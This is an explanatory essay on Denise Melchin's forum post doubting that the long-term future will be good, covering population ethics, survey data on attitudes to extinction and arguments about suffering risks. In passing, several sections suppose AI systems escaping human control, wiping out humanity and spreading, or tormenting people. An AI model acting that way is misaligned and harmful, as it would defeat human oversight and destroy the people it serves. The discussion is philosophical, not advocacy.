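# Denise Melchin's doubt that the long-term future will be good in expectation

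## What does Melchin say about how good the future will be?

Denise Melchin is not convinced that the future will be good, so she cares more about making it good than about making it long or big. This is one of the main reasons she gives in *Why I am probably not a longtermist*, which she published on the Effective Altruism Forum on 23 September 2021. Longtermism is the view that one of the key moral priorities is to change the long-term future for the better. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with the money and time they have.

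Melchin resists an argument that starts from how many people could live in the future. The Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years. If humanity lasted for one per cent of that time, with roughly as many people in each century as in recent ones, a quadrillion more people would live, about ten thousand for each person who has ever lived. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. By that measure, cutting the chance of losing such a future by one in a million is worth as much as a billion lives. This is why longtermists give attention to extinction risk, the risk that humanity dies out, and to existential risk, which also includes any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

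The calculation assumes that those lives will be good and that their existence makes the world better. The second assumption comes from the total view, on which a world is better the more total wellbeing it contains, so adding happy people improves it. Melchin acknowledges that a longtermist need not hold the total view. But someone who holds it and expects future lives to go well has a straightforward reason to want humanity to last a very long time and spread through space. Melchin thinks that doubling the number of people at today's quality of life would be a modest gain at best, and she would much rather improve the lives of people who will exist anyway.

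Melchin organised the post by cruxes, the points her conclusion depends on, and after each she listed what would change her mind. She had looked into most of them only lightly, which explains the "probably" in the title. She argues against a worldview rather than any particular cause, and allows that work longtermists favour may be worth doing for other reasons. She concludes that helping people in the near term is best unless there are bad permanent outcomes to avert or shape in the next few decades.

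### Creating happy people and preventing misery

Melchin's disagreement starts with ethics, before any forecast. She cares about handing the world on in a good state and about people's wellbeing whenever they live, but she disagrees with the total view about people who would otherwise never exist. She values creating happy people, but "much less" than making sure that people are not in misery. It therefore bothers her little if humanity never grows much larger or never leaves the Earth. She is also not greatly alarmed by the potential lost through extinction, though she is by the harm extinction would do in the short term. She adds that this depends on how good and how long she expects the future to be. This condition matters because a small weight on each happy life can still add up to a great deal if there are enough such lives.

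When a commenter was unsure how much she valued good lives, Melchin replied that she "absolutely" values positive experiences, more so for people who already exist but "also somewhat for creating happy people". Another commenter was therefore too strict in taking her to hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be good or bad only by being good or bad for someone, so that adding a happy person is no improvement. She thought she gave creating happy people only "a bit less" priority, relative to avoiding misery, than the longtermists around her did. In the post she had given it "much less" priority, but there she was comparing it with preventing misery, not comparing her priorities with other people's. Both statements can be true if the longtermists she knows also put misery first to some degree. Her view is mildly suffering-focused, the term philosophers use for moral views that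 give preventing suffering more weight than creating happiness.

Several things would lead Melchin to give the long-term future more priority. She wants to count other people's values as well as her own, as long as they hold those values after reflection. If most people in the world turned out to care a lot about a larger long-term population, she would give it much more priority. She would look for agreement across a wide variety of groups rather than simply add up preferences, so that rare worldviews count and no group gains influence by outbreeding the others or imposing its values on them. She would give extra weight to the views of those who suffer most. If they thought the long-term future was worth putting ahead of their own present pain, she would take that very seriously. And if everyone came to live as well as she does, she would happily turn to making the future big and long.

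Commenters on the post offered some evidence about what other people value, though it does not settle much. One suggested that most people value creating happy people, since most adults have or want children. Another responded with a survey that asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Of 213 participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, only 50 judged the step from 80 per cent to extinction to be worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80 per cent. The same commenter reported that, when reminded to consider the long-term consequences, about half of a British sample and under 40 per cent of an American one found extinction uniquely bad. Respondents were more likely to say so when asked to suppose that survival would lead to a utopia. Melchin wants to hear from many kinds of people, and British and American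 samples are narrow. The answers also depended on how good the future was assumed to be, and Melchin doubts that it will be good.

She also said she would change her mind if she were convinced that moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, and that utilitarianism is the correct account of those facts. She had not yet found a plain-language explanation of why realism makes sense. A commenter objected that rejecting realism can't count against longtermism in particular, since it would equally undermine a preference for near-term causes. That is correct, but Melchin is describing what would oblige her to set aside her own weighting of happiness and misery, not using anti-realism as a premise.

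### Whether humanity deserves the enthusiasm

Melchin has the impression that many longtermists think humanity is wonderful and should therefore exist for a long time. She does not think humanity is "inherently super awesome". She says she is not a misanthrope, guesses that her views are about average for a European, and finds much in humanity that she would like to see thrive. But she cannot reconcile longtermists' admiration for humanity with the fact that people are still committing genocide, letting millions die of hunger, and enslaving and torturing other people and billions of animals on factory farms.

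Melchin rejects the common reply that humans are lazy, not evil, and have simply not got round to fixing these problems. She wants people to be good as well as to live good lives, and she thinks laziness is no excuse for failing to be good. Her examples are of people who have the means to do better. Few people who hear about the charities recommended by GiveWell, which assesses how much good charities do per dollar, go on to donate a significant part of their income. People who know about climate change still take intercontinental flights for tourism. Many who have heard about conditions on factory farms still eat meat, and most rich countries spend a tiny share of their budgets on foreign aid.

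She concedes that one can quibble with each example, since some people lack the information, disagree about the facts, do not believe animals are sentient, or have chosen other ways of doing good. Her case rests on the overall pattern that many people have resources to spare while enormous problems remain. Better institutions might use rewards and penalties to get people to behave well. She would welcome the reduction in misery, but she would still be unenthusiastic about a humanity that needs such incentives.

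Melchin says she cares about wellbeing regardless of when it occurs, but adds that this holds only if future people are as morally deserving as people today. This concern is different from the expectation that future lives will contain a lot of suffering, because a population could be comfortable and still fall short of her moral standard. The condition also fits poorly with her own concern for people in misery, since she does not say how bad someone would have to be before their suffering mattered less.

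Evidence about human motives would change Melchin's mind. If people fail to act mostly because they do not know enough, as she takes Max Roser of the statistics site Our World in Data to believe, then information campaigns should have large effects, and she would find such effects persuasive. She also allows that the lack of moral effort she sees may be unusual, since she does not know how seriously people take their obligations in other places and times. She would feel more comfortable with longtermism if its supporters put more effort into producing morally better people by social or medical means, though she admits that this should not affect her worldview.

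Some readers thought Melchin was too harsh. One blamed the limits of human minds, arguing that nobody can keep more than a handful of facts in view at once and that the institutions people build to compensate have blind spots too. This may explain a good deal of neglect, but it does less to explain the cases Melchin picked, where people have heard about the charity or the factory farm and carry on as before. Another commenter asked what humanity was disappointing compared to, given how cruel nature is. Melchin is comparing what people do with what they could do now, and nature's cruelty doesn't affect that comparison.

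### Whether the world is getting better

Melchin heads her last argument about quality "I am unsure whether the future will be better than today." She accepts that extreme poverty has fallen, people live longer and fewer people are enslaved, and she is optimistic that these trends will continue. But she questions how much they show about whether the world is improving overall. Someone who gives great weight to animals on factory farms may not think the world has improved at all. Longtermists also praise the decline of religion, which many other people regret.

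Melchin makes the point more general using the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory, which sorts moral intuitions into several kinds, including care and harm, loyalty and betrayal, and sanctity and degradation. She suggests that most of the celebrated improvements concern care and harm, and that the world may have stood still or got worse in loyalty or sanctity. She worries that the belief in progress depends on a set of values that is fairly uncommon worldwide. She offers no data on loyalty or sanctity, so her argument gives a reason to doubt that the world has improved overall but doesn't show that it hasn't.

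Her other worry is that good trends overshoot. She expects many improvements to fade before they become harmful, but fears that some will not. She thinks individualism and hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure, have both done good but would make the world worse if taken too far, and that society is close to that point or already past it. Trends overshoot because people optimise too narrowly for something that was once a sensible aim, and her clearest example is the pursuit of profit. Together, the two worries weaken the common argument that the future will be good because the world has been improving. The world may not have improved, and even if it has, the causes of the improvement may continue past the point where they help.

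Separately from her arguments, Melchin finds it off-putting that some longtermists look forward to futures she considers worthless. One example is a "hedonium shockwave", in which matter rearranged to produce as much pleasure as possible spreads through space. She says this does not deter her from longtermism. By contrast, she thinks a world in which people only watch Netflix would be "pretty disappointing" but still better than one where people routinely starve.

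In the comments she connected this with Haidt. When a reader recommended writings on the value of the long-term future, Melchin answered that suffering is not the only kind of disvalue, or at least of "nonvalue", and gave meaninglessness as an example. By her standards, then, a future with hardly any pain could still fall short. The reader replied that the other foundations also give reasons to care about the long term, since extinction might count as a betrayal of humanity's traditions and potential, and a long, empty future seems very meaningless too. The reply has force because loyalty and sanctity may make past progress look smaller but can also make the end of humanity look worse, and Melchin uses Haidt to show only the first effect.

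Melchin says less about what would change her mind here than she does elsewhere. She knows that many people are gloomy because they have the basic facts of global development wrong, and she does not want to be one of them. She asks for a better understanding of how different worldviews lead people to see the world as improving or not, but does not say what finding would settle the matter.

### How much she claims

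Melchin writes that she does not think the world is great, but she gives no probability that the future will be good or bad, does not estimate its expected value, and does not claim that extinction would be good. She also does not use the term s-risk (a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale), though readers soon brought it up. One reader thought she meant that the world is "net bad" today and will stay so, which is a much stronger claim than the one she made. Another listed positions that views like hers might lead to, from ranking s-risks above extinction risks to welcoming extinction, but added that she had asserted none of them.

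Melchin has separate doubts about how long the future will be. She wrote that she could not see how a very long future was possible without at least "soft totalitarianism", but later said that this line was not central. Her main concern is that humanity will struggle to reach existential security, a condition in which extinction risks keep falling. People who work on those risks had spent years persuading her that they were large, but a vast future requires them to fall almost to zero. If they do not, fewer people will ever live, so she gives the long term less weight. She would welcome solid arguments about how to reach existential security, and wonders how much of the belief in it rests on more optimism about humanity than she has.

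## Does her argument show that the future may not be good in expectation?

In the first long comment on *Why I am probably not a longtermist*, the commenter argued that the future might be no better than the present and still be extremely good, and that reducing extinction risk would then have "astronomical expected value". If life today is well worth living on the whole, a million more years of the same would be worth having. Melchin's argument therefore gives reason to doubt the sign of the future (whether a future with humanity has a higher or lower expected value than one without it) only if today's world is bad or close to neutral.

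Melchin mostly judges the future against the present. She cares about lock-in, her word for any state humanity can never escape, only where the result would be worse than the current world, as bad, or not much better. Whether the future is good or bad in expectation depends on a different comparison. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, compares possible histories that share the same past but differ in whether humans die out by some date. In that comparison, the present matters only as evidence about the future.

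### How bad is today's world?

Some of Melchin's examples do little to show that the world is bad in this sense. Tourists who take long flights and people who ignore effective charities may make little moral effort and still live happy lives. Genocide, hunger, slavery and torture cause terrible suffering, but they directly affect a minority of the people alive. To bring the total for humans near zero, that minority's suffering would have to cancel out the good in everyone else's lives, or most ordinary lives would have to be barely worth living.

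In the comments on another forum post, *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, one person thought it "highly questionable" that the average human life is positive at all. The reply cited the World Values Survey, an international poll. In its 2014 wave, Egypt was the only country covered where fewer than half of people called themselves happy or very happy, though many poorer countries were missing. The first commenter answered that evolution may have disposed people to overrate their own lives. That weakens the poll as evidence, but it doesn't show that most lives are bad.

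Factory farming supports the premise much more strongly. The same commenter put the number of farmed animals alive today in the tens of billions, several times the human population. If most of them are miserable, and their suffering matters anywhere near as much as a person's, the world could easily be bad overall. Melchin lists these animals among humanity's victims, but she doesn't say how to weigh their suffering against human happiness. A reader who gives it little weight can accept all her examples and still think the world is good.

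### Three possible futures

If today's world is close to neutral, the expected value of the future depends on how likely better and worse futures are and how much they differ from the present. The example below uses invented numbers. "Good" and "suffering" are in the same units, *w* is the weight someone gives to a unit of suffering relative to a unit of good, and extinction counts as 0.

| Future | Probability | Good | Suffering | Value at *w* = 1 | Value at *w* = 2 |
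| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flourishing | 30% | 100 | 10 | +90 | +80 |
| Like today | 50% | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Bad | 20% | 5 | 100 | −95 | −195 |
| **Expected value** | | | | **+8** | **−20** |

For any weight, the expected value is 0.3(100 − 10*w*) + 0.5(10 − 10*w*) + 0.2(5 − 100*w*), which comes to 36 − 28*w*.

With equal weights, the future is good in expectation, although it has only a 30 per cent chance of being better than today. So Melchin could be right to doubt that the future will be better than the present, and humanity's survival could still be good on balance.

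But small changes to the weight or the probabilities could reverse this result. The expected value falls to zero when *w* is about 1.29, so anyone who gives suffering 30 per cent more weight than happiness should think that this mix of futures is worse than none. At equal weights, it also falls to zero if a little over four percentage points of probability move from the flourishing future to the bad one. Melchin gives neither probabilities nor a weight. Her argument can leave someone unconvinced that the expected value is positive, but it doesn't show that it is negative.

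Counting extinction as 0 leaves out the deaths of everyone alive at the time. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* estimates that loss at 247 billion years of life, with 7.6 billion people each losing an average of 32.5 years. Melchin cares about this harm whatever she thinks of the distant future. Counting extinction as 0 also leaves out wild animals, many of which could outlive humanity. Mogensen gives the example of an engineered pandemic, which would be unlikely to wipe out species distantly related to humans.

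### Creating miserable lives and happy ones

Many people feel there is a strong reason not to create a miserable life, but little or no reason to create a happy one. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) defines a strict version, in which adding an unhappy person makes the world worse but adding a happy person makes it neither better nor worse.

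One argument for the asymmetry starts from a person-affecting view, which considers only what is better or worse for someone. If coming into existence with a bad life can be worse for a person than never existing, but coming into existence with a good life can't be better for them, then miserable lives count against an outcome and happy lives don't count in its favour.

In the invented example, the strict asymmetry can by itself determine whether the total is positive or negative. If all the suffering falls in lives that are bad overall and all the good falls in lives that are good overall, the 36 drops out and only −28*w* remains. On this simple way of adding things up, any future with miserable lives in it is worse than extinction, however many happy lives it contains. One commenter on *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* thought that such a view would in practice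 be almost the same as negative utilitarianism, which aims only to reduce suffering. Another thought that anyone truly committed to it should want extinction risk to rise. Philosophers disagree about whether this follows, and Mogensen has argued in a separate paper that the asymmetry does not support anti-natalism, the view that people should stop having children.

One of Melchin's commenters asked whether a person-affecting view makes it morally neutral to create someone who will be tortured, since nobody exists beforehand for whom this would be worse. A defender of the view replied that there would be reason to end such a life once it existed, or that a separate moral rule might forbid creating it, but admitted that these fixes could look ad hoc. The strict asymmetry gives the right answer about torture, but its defenders then have to explain why good lives don't count in the same way.

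Another objection is that the strict asymmetry may be inconsistent. Suppose that a mediocre life is as good as not existing, and that a flourishing life is much better than a mediocre one. It seems to follow that a flourishing life is better than not existing, which the strict asymmetry denies. Defenders can reject this inference by denying that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next, though the commenter who raised the problem couldn't make sense of that. They can also say that no life is comparable with not existing, but then it is hard to compare worlds with different numbers of people. Or they can let the verdict depend on the choices available. On one version, someone who could create a flourishing life, a merely good life or no life may create the flourishing life or none, but not the merely good one.

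It is also hard to specify which people count on a person-affecting view. Almost anything people do now changes who will later be conceived, so if only particular individuals matter, it is hard to explain what is wrong with harming the distant future. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, uses imagined cases in which one person divides into two. He argues that these views either face problems like those of their rivals or are not very person-affecting.

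The intuition behind the asymmetry still has defenders. One commenter argued that it would be perverse to give someone a new desire just to satisfy it, and was equally unmoved by the idea of creating more people to increase freedom in the world.

Melchin's milder view avoids many of these objections because she gives happy lives some value. Enough of them could outweigh misery, so she need not prefer extinction to every imperfect future. But she needs to say how much they count. In the invented example, the expected value is negative if happiness in new lives counts less than about 78 per cent as much as equal suffering. Her phrase "much less valuable" suggests a figure below that, but if flourishing were more likely, the expected value could stay positive at a much lower figure.

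### What other people value

Surveys offer some evidence about other people's considered values, which Melchin wants to count alongside her own, but they can't show whether the future will be good.

Few people seem to hold the strict asymmetry. Caviola and colleagues asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of a million people with exactly neutral lives and judge the effect of adding one extremely happy or one extremely unhappy person. On average, participants thought the happy person improved the world about as much as the unhappy person worsened it. A second study, with 369 participants, found the same symmetry whether the starting world was empty or held ten billion people.

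People did give suffering more weight than happiness when they judged whole populations. In another of these studies, participants accepted that the happiness and suffering in an imagined population were mild and equally intense. On average, they still wanted about 62 per cent of people to be happy, or roughly one and a half happy people for every unhappy one, before they thought it better for the population to exist. When the researchers compared the happiness to falling in love and the suffering to torture, the ratio rose to about three to one. The Center for Reducing Suffering interprets the research as showing that people on average hold a weak asymmetry between happiness and suffering.

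Both ratios are above the 1.29 at which the invented example turns negative, but they are unreliable estimates of *w*. The most common answer in the equal-intensity study was 51 per cent, which is close to equal weight. Participants also responded only weakly to intensity. One group considered a population of extremely happy and mildly unhappy people, on a scale from 1 (mild) to 100 (extreme). Equal weighting would require only about 1 per cent of the population to be happy, but participants asked for 62 per cent on average. They may have wanted a happy majority for its own sake, rather than weighing happiness against unhappiness.

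Survey respondents were closer to Melchin's view on whether humanity should grow. *The Long-Term Future: An Attitude Survey* asked 403 college-educated Americans to choose between two equally happy civilisations, one with a billion people in each generation and one with ten billion. They leaned slightly towards the smaller one, even though they had just read a passage arguing that a bigger population is better. Many who strongly preferred the smaller civilisation mentioned resources or crowding, which they had been told to ignore, but 125 respondents were indifferent. On whether the average person's life would be better in a million years, the mean answer was almost exactly neutral.

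Schubert, Caviola and Faber ran the survey that Melchin's commenters argued over, in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They counted participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they thought the step from 80 per cent of people dying to everyone dying was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80 per cent dying.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions. One was the basic question, and the others replaced humans with zebras, replaced death with sterility, reminded people of the long-term consequences, or described a very long and utopian future for survivors. The researchers repeated all five with 855 Americans, and the basic and utopian versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people whose top cause was reducing existential risk. Among participants who ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome and extinction as the worst, the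 table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British | American | Oxford students | Existential-risk supporters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The effect of the reminder suggests that many people overlook the long run until someone mentions it, and Schubert and colleagues warn against treating the basic answers as considered views. This counts against Melchin, but none of the versions described a future that was like the present or worse. In a separate study of 183 Americans, people who expected a better future tended to judge extinction to be worse, with a correlation of 0.51. On average, participants expected the future to be roughly as good as the present.

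Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed two American samples and one Chinese sample. In each, between 66 and 70 per cent thought extinction within about a century would be bad, 7 to 9 per cent thought it would be good, and the rest chose neither. The strongest reasons participants gave for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those dying. Most had a violent catastrophe in mind, so their answers combine the deaths with the loss of the future. On average, though, participants thought even a painless extinction would be bad.

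When 251 Americans ranked eight issues by importance, they put reducing extinction risk sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. This ranking resembles Melchin's preference for helping people who are badly off now. But in an earlier sample, where the question mentioned no competing issues, 63 per cent agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority.

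## Is there good reason to expect more good than bad?

How good the future will be depends on who will exist, how well they will live, and what the powerful among them will want. Brauner and Grosse-Holz made a detailed optimistic case based on these factors in their 2018 paper *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They add up welfare across all beings, as the total view does. They focus on futures in which humanity's descendants settle other star systems, because most of the beings who might ever live would live in those futures. They count digital minds, and even AI systems that have escaped human control, as descendants.

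### Projecting the present forward

Brauner and Grosse-Holz first ask what would happen if today's world spread through space much as it is. They think most human lives are good and will probably improve. Most farmed animals probably have bad lives, since 93 per cent of them live on factory farms, but the authors expect farming to shrink or become kinder. Wild animals are harder to judge and far more numerous. The authors use estimates of about 10,000 vertebrates and at least 100 million insects and spiders for every person. Most small animals live very briefly and die painfully.

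The answer therefore depends on how much a small animal counts. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a model that gave a positive value when they weighted each being by its number of neurons, and a negative one when they used the square root. If a person has a million times as many neurons as an insect, the insect counts for a millionth of a person under the first rule and a thousandth under the second. Nobody knows which rule is right, if either is. The sign also depends on guesses about how many insects there would be per person and whether people would ever improve wild animals' lives.

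Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that projecting the present forward leaves it unclear whether the future will contain more good than bad. Here they agree with Melchin, who doubts that past progress shows the future will be good. They base their optimism on a different argument.

### What powerful descendants would want

Future agents will probably have much more power to shape the world, so how good the future is depends heavily on what they want for others. Their wishes could match what we would want after careful reflection, be the exact opposite, or concern things we don't care about. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think exact opposition is very unlikely, because there are so many other things to want. For example, an AI system that cares only about making paper clips would not be opposed to happy lives.

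They infer from this that good futures should be better than bad futures are bad. In a good future, agents deliberately use resources to make lives go well. In most bad futures, agents use resources for things that don't matter, and any suffering is a side effect. A unit of resources should do much more good when used deliberately for that purpose than it does harm by accident. The expected value of the future could then be positive even if most futures were mediocre or somewhat bad.

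They also argue that, all else equal, most people would prefer humans and animals to be happy, and few want suffering in general. Laws strengthen this tendency. If 5 per cent of a society wanted to torment some powerless group and the rest objected, far fewer than 5 per cent would probably end up doing it.

Competition might eliminate such kindness over time. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite Paul Christiano's reply that long-run competition favours patience, since a far-sighted altruist also has reason to gather resources and resist selfish rivals. They add Carl Shulman's point that settlers who want to create good lives would be only slightly slower than settlers who just want to expand, because they could expand first and create good lives later. Brian Tomasik, whom they also cite, accepts that altruism might survive but notes that humane values have only mild control over the world today.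 He would be surprised if they had much more in the far future.

Melchin has a further reason to resist this argument. Much of the good in it comes from minds that future agents would design to be as happy as possible, and she considers a universe full of engineered pleasure worthless. By her standards, the largest benefit in the optimistic case would count for little or nothing.

Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, raises a related objection in *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022), a survey of arguments on both sides. Good lives may require many conditions at once, while pain requires very few. If so, well-meaning agents could easily miss the best outcomes, and careless ones could cause a great deal of suffering unintentionally.

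### Lazy, not evil

Brauner and Grosse-Holz write that people cause most of today's suffering because they are indifferent or "lazy", rather than evil. Melchin rejects this defence of humanity, but it also gives a reason to expect less suffering in the future. If people cause suffering only when it saves them trouble, they should stop once a painless method is easier. Tractors replaced horses and oxen on farms, robots could replace forced labour, and meat grown from cells could replace factory farming. The painless method may not have to be the cheapest, since many people will go to a little trouble to avoid cruelty. Some shoppers pay more for eggs from hens kept in better conditions, and hardly anyone does the reverse.

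Melchin answers that laziness is no excuse, but the forecast doesn't depend on whether people deserve praise. Lazy and blameworthy people would still give up factory farming if the substitute were cheaper and tasted as good. She comes closer to a prediction of her own when she writes that if humans were really so great, the risks to the future "would solve themselves", but this shows only that people are not as good as they could be.

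Her examples of people who know about a problem but don't act weaken the forecast more, because they suggest that most people will sacrifice very little to prevent harm. If so, the forecast depends almost entirely on painless methods becoming cheaper.

Technology sometimes makes crueller methods cheaper. Vitamin supplements and antibiotics, for example, helped farmers keep huge numbers of chickens crowded indoors. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect meat substitutes to become more efficient than raising animals, but they acknowledge that lab-grown meat is hard to develop and that meat consumption per person had been rising for more than 50 years.

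Anthis points out that unintended suffering is evidence for both sides. If nobody wanted the misery on factory farms, that suggests people generally mean well. But it also suggests that good intentions have a limited effect on how much suffering there is.

### Suffering on an astronomical scale

Readers of *Why I am probably not a longtermist* disagreed about what counts as an s-risk. One pictured an AI system that enslaves humanity in an "intergalactic torture chamber". Another replied that the term covers any risk of astronomical suffering, including a very large future in which only a small share of experience is suffering. If a future had a million times as many beings as today and one in a thousand was miserable, its miserable beings would outnumber the total number of beings today by a thousand to one. That future could also contain far more happiness than misery, so a future in which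 an s-risk occurs can still be good on the total view.

Such suffering could come about if settlers took wild animals to other planets or simulated them, or if people harmed others out of sadism or revenge. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that some of the most discussed s-risks are side effects of pursuing other goals.

Digital minds are the main example. If computers can run minds that feel, people could create vast numbers of them as workers, experimental subjects or characters in games. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent s-risks, describes "subroutines" within larger AI systems that resemble the pain systems in human brains closely enough to suffer. Their owners might keep running them because they are useful. Mogensen thinks humanity's treatment of animals may be a bad sign for any digital minds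 that people see mainly as tools. One participant in *Discussion Thread*, an Effective Altruism Forum debate about humanity's survival and the quality of its future, thought the expected value of the future could be "really bad" if people treated digital minds as they now treat livestock.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more hopeful. Evolution may have made animals' pain more intense than their pleasure, because one injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can improve them as much. Engineers who design minds would not have to keep any such imbalance. If they could remove most of the suffering without losing much performance, even a little concern for these minds would prevent much of it.

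This again assumes that being kind requires little sacrifice. Pain might be useful for training or motivating digital workers, or players might want game characters with real feelings. Past moral progress is an uncertain guide here. Anthis observes that it has mostly helped a narrow range of beings, and that people often had other reasons for it, as when they extended human rights to enlarge the workforce. Strange digital minds with no political power would have little to offer in return for better treatment.

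Conflict could also lead agents to create suffering deliberately. Anthis gives the example of an agent threatening to torture many simulated copies of a rival unless the rival hands over resources. Carrying out such a threat would mean using resources to produce as much suffering as possible, which the optimistic argument treats as rare. But most threats may work without anyone carrying them out, and agents could commit in advance to ignoring them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect little suffering of this kind because conflict harms all sides, and because a civilisation that survived long enough to settle space would probably be good at cooperating. However, if neither side trusts the other to keep a bargain, they can fail to reach one that would benefit both.

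*Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* gives a probability of about 70 per cent that settling space would cause more suffering than it reduced. The estimate ignores happiness, so it can't show whether the future would be good or bad on the total view. Anthis tried to include both happiness and suffering by scoring the arguments on each side and combining the scores in several ways, along with estimates from other people. The total was highly negative about 30 per cent of the time, weakly negative 40 per cent, weakly positive 30 per cent, and almost never highly positive.

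Those percentages show how the result varied with the method, not how likely the future is to be good or bad. The scores are subjective, and Anthis warns that overlapping arguments are easy to count twice. But Anthis accepts the total view and weighs happiness and suffering equally, so someone can doubt that the future will be very good without holding a suffering-focused view.

### Will future values be good ones?

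The optimistic case relies on future agents wanting roughly what we would want after reflection. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think future agents will be better placed than we are to work out what that is, because they will have more intelligence, more time and better evidence. They might even be able to experience what it is like to be another creature.

Better reflection may still not lead everyone to the same values. Agreement would be more likely if there were moral facts to discover, though Anthis notes that people might discover them and not care. If there are no moral facts, people who want to do whatever is right still have a reason to learn from each other and may come to agree, but people who already want something specific may not. Someone devoted to helping chickens and someone devoted to helping cows could agree on every fact and still spend their money differently.

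Others may never reflect at all. A very long-lived dictator could learn what is good and ignore it, or avoid anyone likely to bring it up. If advanced AI let such a ruler hold power permanently, this would be the kind of lock-in Melchin fears. Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that the values people reach may depend on where they start, and that the values of digital minds could drift quickly without a human brain to constrain them.

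The future could be good even if values never converged. The distances between stars may make settled systems easy to defend, so groups with different values could each keep a share of space. If a tenth of the resources went to people who used them very well, and the rest went to things neither good nor bad, the future would still be good. But the same distances would also protect a group that kept minds in a state of suffering, because outsiders would find it hard to intervene.

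### Leaving the decision to later generations

Someone who can't tell whether the future will be good might still want humanity to survive so that wiser descendants can decide whether to continue, since extinction can't be undone. The value of keeping a choice open is called option value. In 2014 the philosopher William MacAskill wrote that if humanity continues to exist, it can always let itself go extinct later.

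*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of a master's thesis in philosophy, argues that this reason for survival is weak. Later generations would use the option well only if they could change course and wanted to for moral reasons. A humanity that wise and well coordinated would probably have a good future anyway. The worst futures are likely to come from people who are powerful but unwise or divided, and such people are the least likely to correct their mistakes. A small group could also use the option to end a future that was going well.

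Brauner and Grosse-Holz reach the same conclusion and illustrate it with invented numbers. They imagine being unsure whether reflection would lead them to a suffering-focused view or a balanced one, and whether indifferent or good agents will control the future. The table shows the value of settling space in each case.

| View after reflection | Indifferent agents | Good agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
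| Suffering-focused | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced | −5 | +100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75. Good agents who came to hold the suffering-focused view would decide not to settle space, which changes the −10 to 0 and raises the average to −1.25. The −100 stays the same, because indifferent agents would still settle space. In a separate model, where the future's value had a 90 per cent chance of falling between −0.9 and 0.9, Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the option value at 0.07.

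Option value is greater for people who are mainly unsure about ethics, because good descendants could resolve that uncertainty. Melchin is partly in this position, since she wants to give weight to what other people value on reflection. But her complaint about humanity is that people who know better often fail to act. If she is right, more time to learn won't help much.

### What could happen without humanity

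If humanity died out, another intelligent species could evolve on Earth, aliens could settle this part of space, or an AI system that had wiped out humanity could spread in its place. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such a replacement to have values further from ours than future humans would, which gives even pessimists some reason to prefer human survival.

For a pessimist, though, human survival is the better outcome only if the replacement would be much worse than a human future, because the replacement may never appear. If it has a one in four chance of appearing, it must be more than four times as bad. That is possible if the human future would be only slightly bad, but it is hard to see how a replacement could be that much worse than a future that was almost entirely suffering, unless it were also much larger.

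Humanity's descendants might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere in the universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a rough estimate for someone who cares only about reducing suffering. They assume a 20 per cent chance that the universe is already full of beings that matter morally, in which case altruists would use a quarter of their resources to relieve suffering. They also assume that altruists will have 40 times the resources of people who want to cause harm. On these guesses, humanity's descendants would relieve about twice as much suffering as they created.

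The result depends heavily on the 40 to 1 ratio. With the other guesses unchanged, the benefit disappears at about 21 to 1, and at 10 to 1 humanity's descendants would create roughly twice as much suffering as they relieved. The estimate also counts only new suffering that people cause on purpose. It leaves out the suffering of digital workers and other side effects, which are a large part of the pessimists' case.

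Brauner and Grosse-Holz's last argument is that efforts to prevent extinction from a pandemic or nuclear war also help to prevent catastrophes that would kill hundreds of millions of people but leave survivors, which are much more likely. The survivors might rebuild with worse values, or develop dangerous technology in an arms race. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing these outcomes adds about half as much long-term value as preventing extinction does. Christiano, however, thinks a rebuilt civilisation would recover most of its potential for good. A pessimist might add that a collapse would make space settlement less likely. The argument has little bearing on work against misaligned AI, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz think is more likely to kill everyone than to leave survivors.

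## What should one do if survival might turn out good or bad?

Melchin's answer depends on whether anyone can still influence the distant future. In *Why I am probably not a longtermist* she doubts that people can reliably do good that lasts more than about 100 years, "maybe within a factor of 3" (roughly 30 to 300 years). She makes an exception for lock-in, where humanity might enter a permanent state within that time. If people could prevent or shape that state, their work could matter for as long as it lasts. Her examples are extinction and the permanent collapse of civilisation.

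Melchin avoids the term existential risk in this part of her post because she cares only about lock-ins that would leave the world worse than today or not much better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition of the term also includes failing to reach a transhumanist future, in which technology has greatly enhanced human beings, and she does not mind missing that. Whether extinction counts as one of the lock-ins she cares about depends partly on whether today's world is worse than nothing, which she leaves open. If it is, an empty world would be better than today's, leaving aside the deaths.

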